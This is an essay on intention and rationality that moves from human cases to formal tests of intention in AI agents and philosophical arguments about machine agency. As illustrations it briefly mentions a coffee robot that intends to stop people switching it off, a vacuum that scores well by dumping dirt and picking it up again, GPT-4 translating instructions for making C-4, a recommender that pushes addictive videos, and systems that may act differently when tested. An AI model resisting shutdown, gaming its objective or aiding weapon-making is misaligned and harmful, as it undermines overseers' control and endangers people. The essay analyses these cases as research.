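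Holton (2011), in *Norms and the Knobe effect*, argues that someone who knowingly breaks a norm breaks it intentionally, even if he doesn't care about it, but that he follows a norm intentionally only if he lets it guide him. The chairman who harms the environment knowingly breaks a norm, while the one who helps it just happens to comply with one. This also fits a later case of Knobe's, in which a businessman's reorganization violates a Nazi race law as a side effect. People say he violated the law intentionally, though they hardly think he did wrong. The smoothie case is harder for Holton to explain, since no norm forbids paying a dollar more.

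Quillien's causal account of luck can also cover the chairman, if we ask about his attitude to the side effect instead of his desire for it. If he had cared about the environment as people think he should, he would have stopped the harmful programme, so his indifference mattered. He would have started the helpful programme either way. This account has the advantage of explaining judgments about luck and side effects together, and the two do interact. When Knobe had the novice marksman shoot at his aunt and kill her by sheer luck, people said that he killed her intentionally, although Guglielmo and Malle later questioned this finding.

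The two chairmen reason in the same way from the same aim to the same programme, so they are equally rational by their own aims. If people are right to call only the harm intentional, whether someone did something intentionally can depend on more than his aim and his reasoning.

### The rain ceremony

The chairman knew about the side effect, but an effect may also keep a practice going when no participant intends it or knows about it. In 1949, the sociologist Robert Merton called the useful effects of a practice its *manifest functions* if the participants intend and recognize them, and its *latent functions* if they do neither.

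Merton's example was the rain ceremonies of the Hopi, a Native American people of Arizona. The ceremonies don't bring rain, but he pointed out that they strengthen the group by bringing its scattered members together for a common activity. An observer who considers only whether the ceremonies bring rain will call them superstition, and will have trouble explaining why people have kept them up for so long.

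The ceremonies may strengthen the group without surviving for that reason, since many useful effects do nothing to preserve their causes. The philosopher Jon Elster argued that explaining a practice's survival by its benefits requires a feedback loop. The ceremony must strengthen the group, without anyone intending or recognizing this, and the stronger group must keep the ceremony going. That might happen if villages that gave up their ceremonies tended to break apart, leaving mainly those that had kept them. Elster thought that social scientists who offer such explanations rarely show that a loop exists, and Merton doesn't show one for the ceremonies either.

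If there is such a loop, holding the group together would be something like the ceremony's proper function, as pumping blood is the heart's. This would explain why the ceremony exists, but it can't make dancing rational for a dancer who wants rain and doesn't know about the loop. She is like the woman who threw away her rope without seeing the drowning man.

The dancer is still acting rationally, given her beliefs, if she believes that dancing brings rain. It is harder to say whether her evidence supports that belief. If people hold the ceremony in the season when rain usually comes, rain will often follow it, and she would need to know what happens in years without a ceremony to discover that it makes no difference. She may also dance because she considers it her duty, whether or not it rains, in which case her act is value-rational in Weber's sense. Merton may also have been too quick to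 assume that the participants don't notice what they gain from the ceremony, since people who travel some distance to dance with their relatives usually know that they are glad to see them.

A dancer who recognized that the ceremony helps hold the group together could dance for that reason. Her act would be rational by its expected effects even if she had no hope of rain, but for her the function would no longer be latent. If everyone danced for that reason alone, the ceremony might hold the group together less well, since the belief that they are doing something about the rain presumably helps unite the dancers.

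## Formal definitions of intention for artificial agents

A dancer in the rain ceremony can tell an observer whether she came for the rain or to see her relatives, but a robot vacuum cleaner can't explain why it turned left. In some older systems, programmers wrote an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions into its code. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* that anyone can read such intentions directly from the code. Systems that learn from data don't have intentions written into their code, so computer scientists have looked for definitions of intention that they can calculate or test. These definitions leave open whether the systems really have intentions.

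### The textbook rational agent

The best-known AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, judges an agent's rationality by the expected effects of its actions. Designers give the agent a performance measure, which scores how well things go in its surroundings. A rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected score, given what it has observed and any knowledge its designers built in.

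This is close to judging the woman on the jetty by her evidence, so an action that fails through bad luck can still be rational. But she herself wanted the man to live, whereas a vacuum cleaner's score comes from its designer. Suppose the designer scores the cleaner by how much dirt it picks up. Russell and Norvig note that it could then maximize its score by dumping the dirt back on the floor and picking it up again, which would be rational by their definition.

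A much simpler cleaner might also do as well as its sensors allow by following the rule "if the floor here is dirty, suck, and otherwise move on". It would not need to represent the score internally. This suggests the objection that the definition describes what the designer wants and how well the machine delivers it, but not the machine's own reasons. The objection is a little unfair to the textbook, because Russell and Norvig want to help people build good machines and allow that the score may exist only in the designer's mind, but it is a good reason not to infer a machine's intentions from its score.

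### Bob's garage

Another way to find an agent's reasons is to ask what would have made it equally happy to do something else. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, make this precise with a *structural causal influence model*, which is a diagram of the agent's situation with three kinds of variable:

- A *decision* variable stands for what the agent chooses.
- *Chance* variables stand for other things that can vary, such as whether an insurer pays.
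- *Utility* variables stand for how good the result is for the agent.

An arrow from one variable to another means that the first can affect the second. An arrow into the decision shows something the agent knows when it chooses. The model also includes rules for calculating each variable from those that point to it and from background conditions outside the agent's control. A complete list of those conditions is a *setting*. The agent usually doesn't know which setting it is in, so the model gives each one a probability, and each policy then has an expected utility. To assess intentions, we draw the diagram to match the agent's beliefs about the world.

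Under Ward and colleagues' basic definition, an agent intended to cause outcome *o* with action *a* if guaranteeing that another action would also cause *o* would make that other action at least as good for the agent as *a*.

Their first example is Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the insurer will pay him 100 and the garage is worth 60 to him. Burning it then gains him 100 − 60 = 40, and leaving it alone gains him 0. We can test each result of the fire in turn.

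- *The payout.* If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 100, which is better than 40. So he intended to get the money.
- *The car.* If something else were going to destroy Alice's car anyway, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0. So he didn't intend to destroy the car.
- *The garage.* If lightning were about to burn down the garage, he would collect the insurance without striking a match and end up with the same 40. So he intended the garage to burn, as a means to the money, although he would rather have kept it.

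An outcome can pass this test only if a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision through that outcome to its utility. The loss of Alice's car fails because Bob doesn't care about it, so no arrow leads from it to his utility. But an outcome can have such a path and still fail. Suppose Bob disliked Alice and valued the loss of her car at 5. Burning the garage would then be worth 45 to him, while leaving the garage alone would be worth only 5 even if she were guaranteed to lose the car, so he would welcome her loss without having burned the garage to cause it.

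The same definition applies to robots. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and work the espresso machine, because it could skip either step if someone else were certain to do it. If it also has to stop people from switching it off before the coffee is ready, it intends to do that too.

Some acts have several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Suppose Alice gives money to charity at a cost of 3. She helps people, impresses her friends and gets a tax deduction, each worth 2 to her, so giving is worth 6 − 3 = 3. If she could have one of these benefits without giving, keeping the money would be worth only 2, so she would still give. If she could have two, keeping it would be worth 4, so she wouldn't give. Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that would change the agent's choice if they were guaranteed anyway, provided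 that no smaller set would do. Each of the three benefits belongs to such a pair, so Alice intends all three. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter, but she doesn't intend this, because adding it to a pair makes no difference to her choice.

### The robot surgeon

The remaining refinement deals with chance. In a case Ward and colleagues take from earlier work by Hal Ashton, a robot surgeon operates on a patient who will certainly die without surgery and will probably die with it. Suppose the operation saves the patient in the 10% of settings where the tumour is treatable, and survival is worth 100. Operating is then worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, and withholding surgery is worth 0.

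The operation fails and the patient dies. The robot did not intend the death, because the patient would have died without surgery anyway, and withholding surgery was still worth 0. To test whether the robot intended the patient to survive, we guarantee survival only in the settings where the operation would have achieved it. Withholding surgery is then also worth 10, so the robot did intend the patient to survive.

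The full definition combines these steps. Let π be the agent's policy and π′ an alternative. The agent intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if that outcome belongs to a set of outcomes Y, and that setting to a set of settings W, such that

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed in W as π would leave it)

and no smaller Y or W would do. For the surgeon, Y contains only the patient's fate and W contains only the treatable settings.

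Because the patient died, this formula strictly doesn't specify what the robot intended in that setting. But the robot couldn't tell that setting from a treatable one, and it chose to operate because of the treatable ones, so it is reasonable to say it was trying to treat the patient.

The definition uses the agent's beliefs to exclude some accidents. For example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, but is so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis believes the pedestrian is someone else, so he has no reason to hit him, and the definition correctly implies that he doesn't intend to.

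But suppose he recognized his uncle in the road and the shock made him lose control. His model would connect hitting the pedestrian with killing his uncle. If we represent the swerve as his decision, the definition implies that he intended the death. We can decline to represent it that way, since he didn't decide to swerve, but then we rely on a distinction between deciding and losing control that the definition doesn't supply. The climber whose hands opened on the rope raises the same difficulty.

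### Trolleys and sleeping viewers

Ward and colleagues built their definition on one from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the psychologist Max Kleiman-Weiner. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that an agent maximizes expected utility. Roughly, the agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had the act not affected whether that outcome occurred.

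In one version of the philosopher Judith Thomson's trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one man. If the man were going to die anyway, someone who wants to save the five would still pull the lever, so that person doesn't intend his death. In a second version, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. If the trolley were going to hit him and stop anyway, there would be no reason to pull the lever, so the person who pulls it does intend to hit him. People usually judge pulling the lever less permissible in the second version.

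The two definitions agree about these cases. They disagree about some outcomes that the agent can't affect. As Ward and colleagues restate the older definition, an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The agent intends to influence the variable concerned.
2. The outcome is possible under the agent's policy.
3. No other possible outcome of that variable would be better for the agent.

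Suppose an algorithm recommends videos and gets a utility of 1 whenever a user watches. It has no information about users' tastes, so it shows addictive videos, which every user who is awake will watch. One user in ten falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm a utility of 5 whatever it shows. The expected utility of showing addictive videos is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. If the algorithm always showed comedy, half of the users who are awake would watch, and its expected utility would be 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.95.

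The algorithm does intend to influence what users do, because if they behaved the same way regardless, comedy would also be worth 1.4. But its best possible outcome is a sleeping user, so the older definition implies that it intends users to fall asleep, which it can't bring about, and doesn't intend anyone who is awake to watch. Ward and colleagues' definition avoids this because it is applied to particular settings. Guaranteeing that users who are awake and dislike comedy would watch anyway raises the value of showing comedy by 0.45, to 1.4. The algorithm therefore intends those users to watch and doesn't intend anyone to fall asleep.

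Ward and colleagues prove that, under their definition, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision actually causes that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

### Testing trained systems

Nobody can simply look up the causal model that a trained system uses, if it uses one, so Ward and colleagues offer a second, behavioural definition. An observer fixes an outcome in the world and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, the agent intended that outcome, again provided that no smaller intervention would have had the same effect.

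Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the agent responds optimally to every possible change in its surroundings and changes its policy only when doing so strictly increases its expected utility. These are strong conditions, and without them the behavioural definition applies very broadly. For example, a thermostat seems to intend a warm room because it turns off the heating once the room is warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their test may ascribe intent to a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate the more a system behaves like a utility maximizer.

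Ward and colleagues apply the test to other researchers' experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to get past obstacles to reach a coin, normally at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on such levels and then put a coin directly in front of it. The agent still carried on to the end of the level, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it hadn't intended to get the coin. Another agent had trained on levels with coins in many different places. It stopped heading for the end of the level when the coin was right in front of it, so they conclude that it did intend to get the coin.

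Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment supports only a weaker version of the first conclusion, that the coin wasn't a sufficient reason on its own. The agent might have had several reasons for moving right, as Alice had for giving to charity. A full test would have to fix every combination of outcomes, which they acknowledge is infeasible.

They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, by adding a sentence to a prompt and comparing the answers with and without it.

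| Situation | First answer | What they changed | New answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user fears a heart attack and asks about chewing aspirin | Call for emergency help and don't self-treat | An ambulance is already coming | Chew an aspirin, unless allergic | It intended the user to get help |
| Its instructions are to make the user say "banana" | Hints at a long yellow fruit | The user has already said "banana" | Agrees and stops hinting | It intended the user to say "banana" |
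| The same instructions | The same hints | The user has said "apple" | Keeps hinting | It didn't intend "apple" |
| A user asks for a translation of French instructions for making C-4, an explosive | Translates them | The user already knows how to make C-4 | Refuses | It intended the user to know how to make C-4 |

In another version, the prompt states that the user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first steers the user towards "monkey" and moves on once the user has said it, as the definition predicts when getting the user to say "monkey" is a means to getting them to say "banana".

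The result about explosives looks wrong. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what it was translating until the new sentence mentioned C-4, in which case it resembles Louis, who didn't recognize his uncle. They also suggest that it may have understood all along and that the new sentence may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm, in which case it may have intended to instruct the user. Either way, the added sentence did more than fix an outcome. This is a general problem for testing language models, because the observer can change the situation only by telling the model something, and the words may affect its answer for other reasons. The tests are also single examples, with no figures for how often GPT-4 answers in these ways.

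### Close to the best, close to the worst

Cano Córdoba and colleagues take another approach, designed for investigating harm after it has happened. They represent the situation as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each new state. They then choose an event, such as a collision, and compute three probabilities of reaching it from a given state: the highest that any policy could achieve (P_max), the lowest (P_min), and the one that the agent's own policy gives (P_agent). Two measures follow:

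scope of agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The scope of agency measures how much the agent could affect the event. The quotient is 1 if the agent acts as though it were trying to bring the event about, and 0 if it acts as though it were trying to prevent it.

To assess a whole sequence of states, they average the scope of agency and take a weighted average of the quotients, giving more weight to states where the agent had more influence. Suppose a car passes through three states before hitting a pedestrian:

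| State | P_min | P_max | P_agent | Scope of agency | Intention quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in view | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.875 |
| Getting closer | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| Braking too late | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The average scope of agency is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.5. The weighted quotient is

(0.8 × 0.875 + 0.6 × 0.83 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 1.5 ≈ 0.81

A simple average of the quotients would be only 0.60. With the weighting, braking hard at the last moment counts little in the car's favor, because by then it could hardly affect the result.

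Cano Córdoba and colleagues count a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and a quotient of 0.25 or less as evidence against it, provided the scope of agency is at least 0.5. They chose these thresholds for illustration, and a court could demand stricter ones.

In their simulation, a car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road after a parked truck has blocked its view. The quotient was 0.73, but the scope of agency was only 0.18, so they could draw no conclusion. They then generated similar collisions, five at a time, varying how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there. After 20 of these, the average quotient was 0.84 and the scope of agency had reached 0.50, so they concluded there was evidence of intention.

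They were right at least about the car's programming, which Cano Córdoba discloses in his thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025). The car was programmed to reach the end of the street and to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. For a second car, the quotient settled at about 0.53, and 100 collisions weren't enough to reach a verdict. A third car scored 0.14, which counted as evidence against intention.

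According to the thesis, an agent that intends an event may still fall short of P_max because its training stopped too early, it is balancing several goals, or it learned in an environment slightly different from the one in which it acts. The thesis also defines an agent as *committed* to an event if, from some point on, its quotient stays high whenever the event is still possible and not yet assured. This resembles the persistence that Bratman expects of intentions.

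The method doesn't represent the agent's beliefs, which Cano Córdoba and colleagues consider an intrinsic limitation. A car that never checks for pedestrians and always speeds through crossings might have a high quotient for hitting them. We would normally call its behaviour reckless, or blame whoever programmed it, but we wouldn't say it was trying to hit anyone.

### Intention without planning

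The car's program contained its goal, and Ward and colleagues' first definition assumes that an agent has a model of how its actions affect the world. Many trained agents have no such model. A *model-free* reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions tend to earn reward. After training, it takes the action its policy assigns to its current state, but it can't predict what that action will do.

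Ashton and Franklin argue that such an agent can still meet Duff's legal definition of intention. If the reward function favours a result, the agent could plausibly be said to want it. Training also made the agent more likely to choose acts that had raised the chance of that result, so it could be said to act on a belief that the act might work. Ashton and Franklin concede that this may be "stretching belief too far".

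They therefore also consider Duff's test of failure. Many of these agents learn a *value function*, which estimates how much reward they can expect from each state. If an act leads to a state with a much lower value than expected, that might count as a failure by the agent's own standard, even though the agent had not predicted any particular outcome.

Human habits offer some support for this view. An experienced driver changes gear intentionally without planning to. A lifeguard who throws a rope before she has time to think also seems to act on purpose. But unlike a model-free agent, both could say afterwards what they were doing. Ashton and Franklin conclude that we may be able to call such an agent's behaviour intentional only if we consider the agent together with the environment in which it learned.

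The first CoinRun agent was rewarded in training for getting the coin, so its reward function suggests that it wanted the coin. Its behaviour suggests that it was heading for the end of the level. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so nothing in the agent's experience distinguished the two goals. Behaviour seems the better guide here, because the reward reflects what the trainers wanted the agent to learn, and it may have learned something else. The same objection was raised earlier against the textbook definition.

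### Scoring the whole system

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose measuring how far a system as a whole behaves like an intentional agent. They call this *functional intentionality* and don't claim that it involves consciousness. Evaluators would give the system tasks and score it from 0 to 4 on five dimensions:

- *Purpose*: whether it keeps to a goal despite distractions.
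- *Foresight*: whether it anticipates the consequences of its actions.
- *Volition*: whether it starts tasks without a prompt.
- *Temporal commitment*: whether it keeps to a plan over time and after interruptions.
- *Coherence*: whether its steps and explanations fit together.

The overall score is the average of the five. An overall score below 1 puts a system at level 0, and level 4 starts at 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari give only one example, a hypothetical system that drafts contracts. They score it at about 3.0 overall, the bottom of level 3, but don't report its separate scores.

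They have no measurements of real systems, and they describe the test as a proposal that still needs validation. They don't yet know whether different evaluators would give the same scores, and a system might behave differently when someone is testing it. The equal weighting is also questionable. A system with no foresight but perfect scores on everything else would average 3.2 and reach level 3, although an agent that anticipates nothing can hardly intend the consequences of its actions.

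### Three drops from a drone

Suppose a rescue drone can drop a float to a drowning man or keep hovering. Saving him has a utility of 100 for the drone, and he will drown if it hovers.

- *The failed act.* The float has a 70% chance of reaching him. It falls short and he drowns.
- *The lucky success.* A gale reduces the chance to 1%, but the float lands beside him and he lives.
- *The foreseen side effect.* The drop is certain to scare gulls off their nests, which makes no difference to the drone's utility.

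By the textbook definition, dropping the float is rational in all three cases, since it is worth 70 or 1 and hovering is worth nothing. The definitions of intention give these verdicts:

| Definition | Failed act: did it intend to save him? | Lucky success: did it intend to save him? | Side effect: did it intend to scare the gulls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues, from the drone's own model | Yes | Yes | No |
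| Ward and colleagues, from behaviour | Yes, if it would hover were he already safe | Yes, on the same condition | No, if it would still drop the float were the gulls already gone |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cano Córdoba and colleagues | Yes by the quotient, but their procedure doesn't cover it | Not enough evidence | Yes |
| Ashton and Franklin, using Duff's test | Yes | Yes | No |
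| Chiappetta and Mahari | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |

They also need different information about the drone:

| Definition | Its goals | Its model of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues, from the drone's own model | We know its utilities, and it chooses by them | We know its causal model |
| Ward and colleagues, from behaviour | We needn't know them, but it must pursue them almost perfectly | It must match the observer's |
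| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | We know its utilities, and it maximizes them | We know the probabilities it gives to different causal models |
| Cano Córdoba and colleagues | We test one possible goal at a time | We need a correct model of the world, but not the drone's beliefs |
| Ashton and Franklin | Its reward or value function reveals them | It needs none, but we need to know how it was trained |
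| Chiappetta and Mahari | We judge whether it keeps to a goal | We judge its foresight from its behaviour |

In the case where the drone succeeds by luck, "yes" means only that it dropped the float in order to save him. Ward and colleagues distinguish this from saving him intentionally. People might deny that the drone did so intentionally when success was so unlikely, as they do with the novice marksman. Ashton, like Duff, holds that an agent can intend an unlikely result.

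Cano Córdoba and colleagues' measure is inconclusive about the lucky success because the drone's scope of agency is only 0.01. Trying similar cases with less wind could provide the missing evidence. For the failed act, their procedure can only show that the drone wasn't trying to let the man drown, because it starts from a sequence that ends in the event under investigation, and this one ends with him drowning. From the moment before the drop, the drone's quotient for saving him is 1 and its scope of agency is 0.7, which would be strong evidence that it was trying to save him if the procedure could use these figures.

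The measure gives the wrong result for the gulls. The drone could have left them alone by hovering, but it chose a course that was certain to scare them, so its quotient and scope of agency are both 1. We could correct this by comparing the drone only with policies that try equally hard to save the man, as the method allows. All of them would scare the gulls, so the scope of agency would fall to zero and the evidence of intent would disappear. But to choose those policies, we would already have to know that the drone was trying to save him.

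## Whether artificial agents can act intentionally

Some philosophers think the rescue drone wasn't trying to save the man, or to do anything else. In their view, the formal definitions measure how closely a machine's behaviour resembles intentional action, and even behaviour that resembled it perfectly would not be intentional.

*Digital Humanism* (Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld, 2022) describes a case where this seems right. A customer arranged liability insurance, but an employee misunderstood him and entered a wider policy than he wanted. The company's software activated the contract and debited his account. When he blocked the payments, it sent him notices and then letters threatening legal measures. This continued for weeks until he reached a person who stopped it. The company admitted that no person had decided to take any of these steps. The letters read as if someone was determined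 to get his money, but nobody at the company wanted him to pay for a policy he hadn't bought, and it is hard to believe that the software wanted this.

### Deciding and simulating a decision

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld think that all present software is like this. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Acting intentionally requires acting for reasons of one's own.
2. Engineers give software its values and its way of weighing data by probabilities, and a calculation does the rest.
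3. Such a calculation can simulate weighing reasons, but it isn't weighing reasons.
4. So software has no reasons of its own and doesn't act intentionally.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld argue that nobody decides in the moments before a crash what a self-driving car will do, because people decided that earlier, when they chose how to program it. If the car learns from examples, people still choose the examples, decide which answers are correct and decide when it has learned enough. An instructor may make much the same choices for a learner driver, but the learner can consider reasons for and against swerving, which people can do in seconds and without words. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld deny that the car can do this.

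This denial might seem to follow from structural rationality, Nida-Rümelin's theory that a choice is rational if it fits a larger structure of action that the agent endorses. Software that scores one option after another seems to have no such structure. It has made no promises, and it acts on a request only if complying raises the score. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld add that we expect a friend's motives to fit together. We would stop crediting him with integrity if he always said what he thought people expected to hear.

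However, the theory supports the denial less than it seems to. Nida-Rümelin accepts that we can describe anyone with coherent preferences as maximizing expected utility, whatever her reasons are. So a machine's maximizing something doesn't show that it has no reasons. If engineers built an assistant that kept to its policies, did things because people asked, and turned down bribes without first working out their value, its behaviour would have the structure that the theory requires. To deny that the assistant endorsed this structure, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld would need a separate argument that software has no attitudes.

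Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld draw on an argument by the philosopher John Searle. In 1980 Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters to the rules and passes back answers so good that a Chinese speaker would conclude that someone in the room understands the language, but he still doesn't understand a word. Searle argues that a computer running a program is in the same position, and Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld conclude that it has no intentions or expectations either.

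Many critics reply that the man in Searle's Chinese room is only part of a system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as a person can understand English though none of her brain cells does. Searle answered that if the man memorized the rules and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. The critics can reply that a man who had memorized that many rules might be running a second mind without knowing it. That sounds far-fetched, but so does memorizing all those rules, and it is hard to know how far to trust our reactions to the case.

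Nida-Rümelin's essay *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI* endorses a more radical argument that Searle published in 1990. Physics can describe everything in a computer without mentioning symbols or rules. People assign symbols to the computer's electrical states, so it follows a program only relative to them. One could object that physics can also describe everything in a brain without mentioning beliefs, which doesn't show that people have none. Nida-Rümelin can reply that people know about their own beliefs at first hand. That is a good reason to think that people have beliefs, but it has no bearing on whether computers do.

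The essay also argues that having a mental state is different from behaving in a certain way, since someone at the dentist can be in pain without showing it. This is right about pain, but intentions need not feel like anything. A woman who intends to sail on Saturday has that intention even while she is asleep. So a machine's lack of feelings would not show that it has no intentions, unless intentions depend on feelings in some less obvious way.

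Another argument comes from mathematics. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of rules that a computer could follow, and that covers basic arithmetic, leaves some truths of arithmetic unprovable by those rules. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld conclude that human reasoning isn't an algorithm, because people can justify beliefs that no algorithm can check. A common objection is that a person can see that Gödel's unprovable statement is true only if she knows that the rules are consistent, and people may not know this about whatever rules their own brains follow. The argument is also about what people can do, so it leaves open whether an algorithm could have intentions, since wanting something doesn't require being better than an algorithm at arithmetic.

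The denial therefore rests mainly on Searle's argument. Some of the supporting examples are out of date, such as the picture puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs, which software can now solve. But this does little to weaken the denial, because Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld say that even a perfect simulation of thinking would not be thinking. They limit their claim to current digital technology and don't rule out that software will one day have mental states.

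Nagl (2022), in *Digital Technology*, agrees that human action differs crucially from its simulation, but he calls structural rationality "quite problematic". He compares algorithms with what Kant called imperatives of skill, which prescribe how to reach an end, whether or not the end is good. In Kant's example, a doctor's instructions for curing a man and a poisoner's for killing him are of equal worth if both work. Nagl thinks algorithms never go beyond such imperatives, whereas human practical reason also judges ends. He proposes to improve Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's position with Barbara Herman's analysis of moral judgment and Allen Wood's reflections on human dignity.

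This may well be a better account of what machines lack as moral judges. It doesn't show that they lack intentions, because a poisoner who never asks whether his goal is good still poisons his victim intentionally.

### The best explanation

We often predict what something will do by assuming that it has certain beliefs and goals and will act sensibly given them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this taking the *intentional stance*. He defined an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way, so on his view we don't also need to find out whether it really has beliefs.

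*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) adapts this for people who think it makes agency a matter of interpretation. If we explain a system's behaviour best by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals, List takes that as evidence that it is one, not as what makes it one. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't what makes them able to. List thinks we already have good reasons to explain some AI systems this way.

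He also gives two tests for whether a mental state controls an action. Suppose a committee member intends to vote yes and raises her arm. Without the intention she would not have raised it, and with the same intention in similar circumstances she would have raised it again. The exact state of her brain fails the first test, because her arm would still have gone up if a few cells had fired slightly differently. We can apply the same tests to the rescue drone. Without the goal of saving the man, it would not have dropped the float, and with that goal it would still have dropped it if he had been a metre further out. Its exact electrical state explains the drop less well, since many other states would have led to the same drop.

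List rejects the objection that the drone is just a mechanism, arguing that describing something at a low level doesn't make a higher-level description false. A person is also a biophysical system, and Dennett pointed out that each of us is made of about a hundred trillion cells, none of which has a mind.

A harder problem is that the test may count too many things as agents. We can describe a thermostat as wanting the room to be warm and believing that it is cold. According to List, treating something as an agent has to explain its behaviour better than the alternatives do. We can explain a thermostat or a simple chess computer well without mentioning beliefs, so we shouldn't attribute any to them. Dennett attributed beliefs more freely, and used chess computers as a standard example of the intentional stance.

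List adds that if a system is so complex that other explanations are practically infeasible, we have the same grounds for calling it an agent as we have with people. This seems to make agency depend on our ability to explain the system. If engineers found a simple mechanical explanation of the drone, it would be odd to say that it had stopped being an agent. List can reply that only our evidence for its agency would have changed, which is an advantage of his version over Dennett's. He could also say that an explanation by goals is sometimes better even when others are available. Two drones with different electronics may both drop floats near swimmers, and "it was trying to save him" explains both drops.

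Language models may give inconsistent answers to different users, or to the same question in different words, which suggests that they have no stable beliefs. List cites the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that representing the world accurately could help a model predict text, so training might produce beliefs as a by-product. He also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably encode where places are and when things happened. This work supports the idea that models have something like beliefs, but it is much weaker evidence that they want anything.

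Many systems also do nothing until someone prompts them. For this reason, Sven Nyholm has argued that we should see their agency as part of a collaboration in which people initiate, supervise and manage what the machines do. List compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. The comparison works for a drone that patrols a coast for months after one instruction. It is less convincing for a chatbot that answers one question and stops, because a hibernating animal wakes with its old goals.

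### More agency and less

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, thinks we learn more by asking how much agency a system has, and of what kind. Leonard Dung distinguishes five dimensions. Four of them come in lesser and greater forms:

| Dimension | Lesser form | Greater form |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | It seeks out certain states and tries to keep them when something disturbs them | It compares actions by the expected value of their outcomes, which it represents |
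| Autonomy | It starts acting without a prompt | It also relies mostly on what it has learned, and can develop new goals |
| Efficacy, or impact | It controls something while a person supervises | It changes the physical world without help |
| Planning | It has learned that some results are useful for getting others | It makes coherent plans over long periods |

Dung follows Dennett on the lesser form of goal-directedness. Bacteria and chess programs have goals in this sense, but pocket calculators don't, because there is no state that a calculator keeps seeking out. Dung treats this minimum as necessary for agency, so a robot that chose its movements at random would not be an agent, whatever effects those movements had.

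A chatbot that can only produce text has the goal of predicting text accurately. But it lacks autonomy, because it waits for a prompt, and it lacks efficacy, because a person has to act on what it writes. Connecting it to tools it can operate itself would change its score. A woman with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with her eyes, has very little efficacy but scores high on every other dimension of agency. Dung holds that one system has more agency overall than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. So we can't say whether this woman has more agency overall than a robot that acts effectively in the world but can't reflect on anything.

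Dung's fifth dimension is intentionality, the ability to act for reasons. Patrick Butlin argues that some trained systems already have it. A *model-based* reinforcement learning system represents what its actions will lead to and how valuable the results are, and chooses accordingly. Butlin concludes that it acts on facts that count in favour of its actions, given its goals. Dung thinks this describes only the greater form of goal-directedness. When someone reaches for a cup, her brain may calculate the results of different finger movements, but she can't reflect on those calculations, and they aren't her reasons for reaching.

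Dung therefore proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, and endorse or revise them. To have beliefs, it must have information that it can combine with different goals and correct when it gets new evidence. He thinks some present or near-future systems might meet the belief condition. The lifeguard who throws a rope before she has time to think still meets both conditions, because she is able to reflect on her reasons.

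The condition on reflection looks too strict for dogs and infants, which seem to do things on purpose. Dung claims only that beliefs and reflection together are enough, and leaves open whether a simpler creature could act for reasons in some other way. That is a sensible reply, but it means we can't use his account to rule out intentional action in a system without reflection.

Dung and the philosophers who deny that software has intentions disagree most clearly about a machine that behaves and functions exactly like a person. Dung finds it implausible that such a machine would not be an agent, while Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld would say that it was only simulating one. Dung's account also doesn't require consciousness, though he thinks it is an open question whether anything could score high on every dimension without being conscious.

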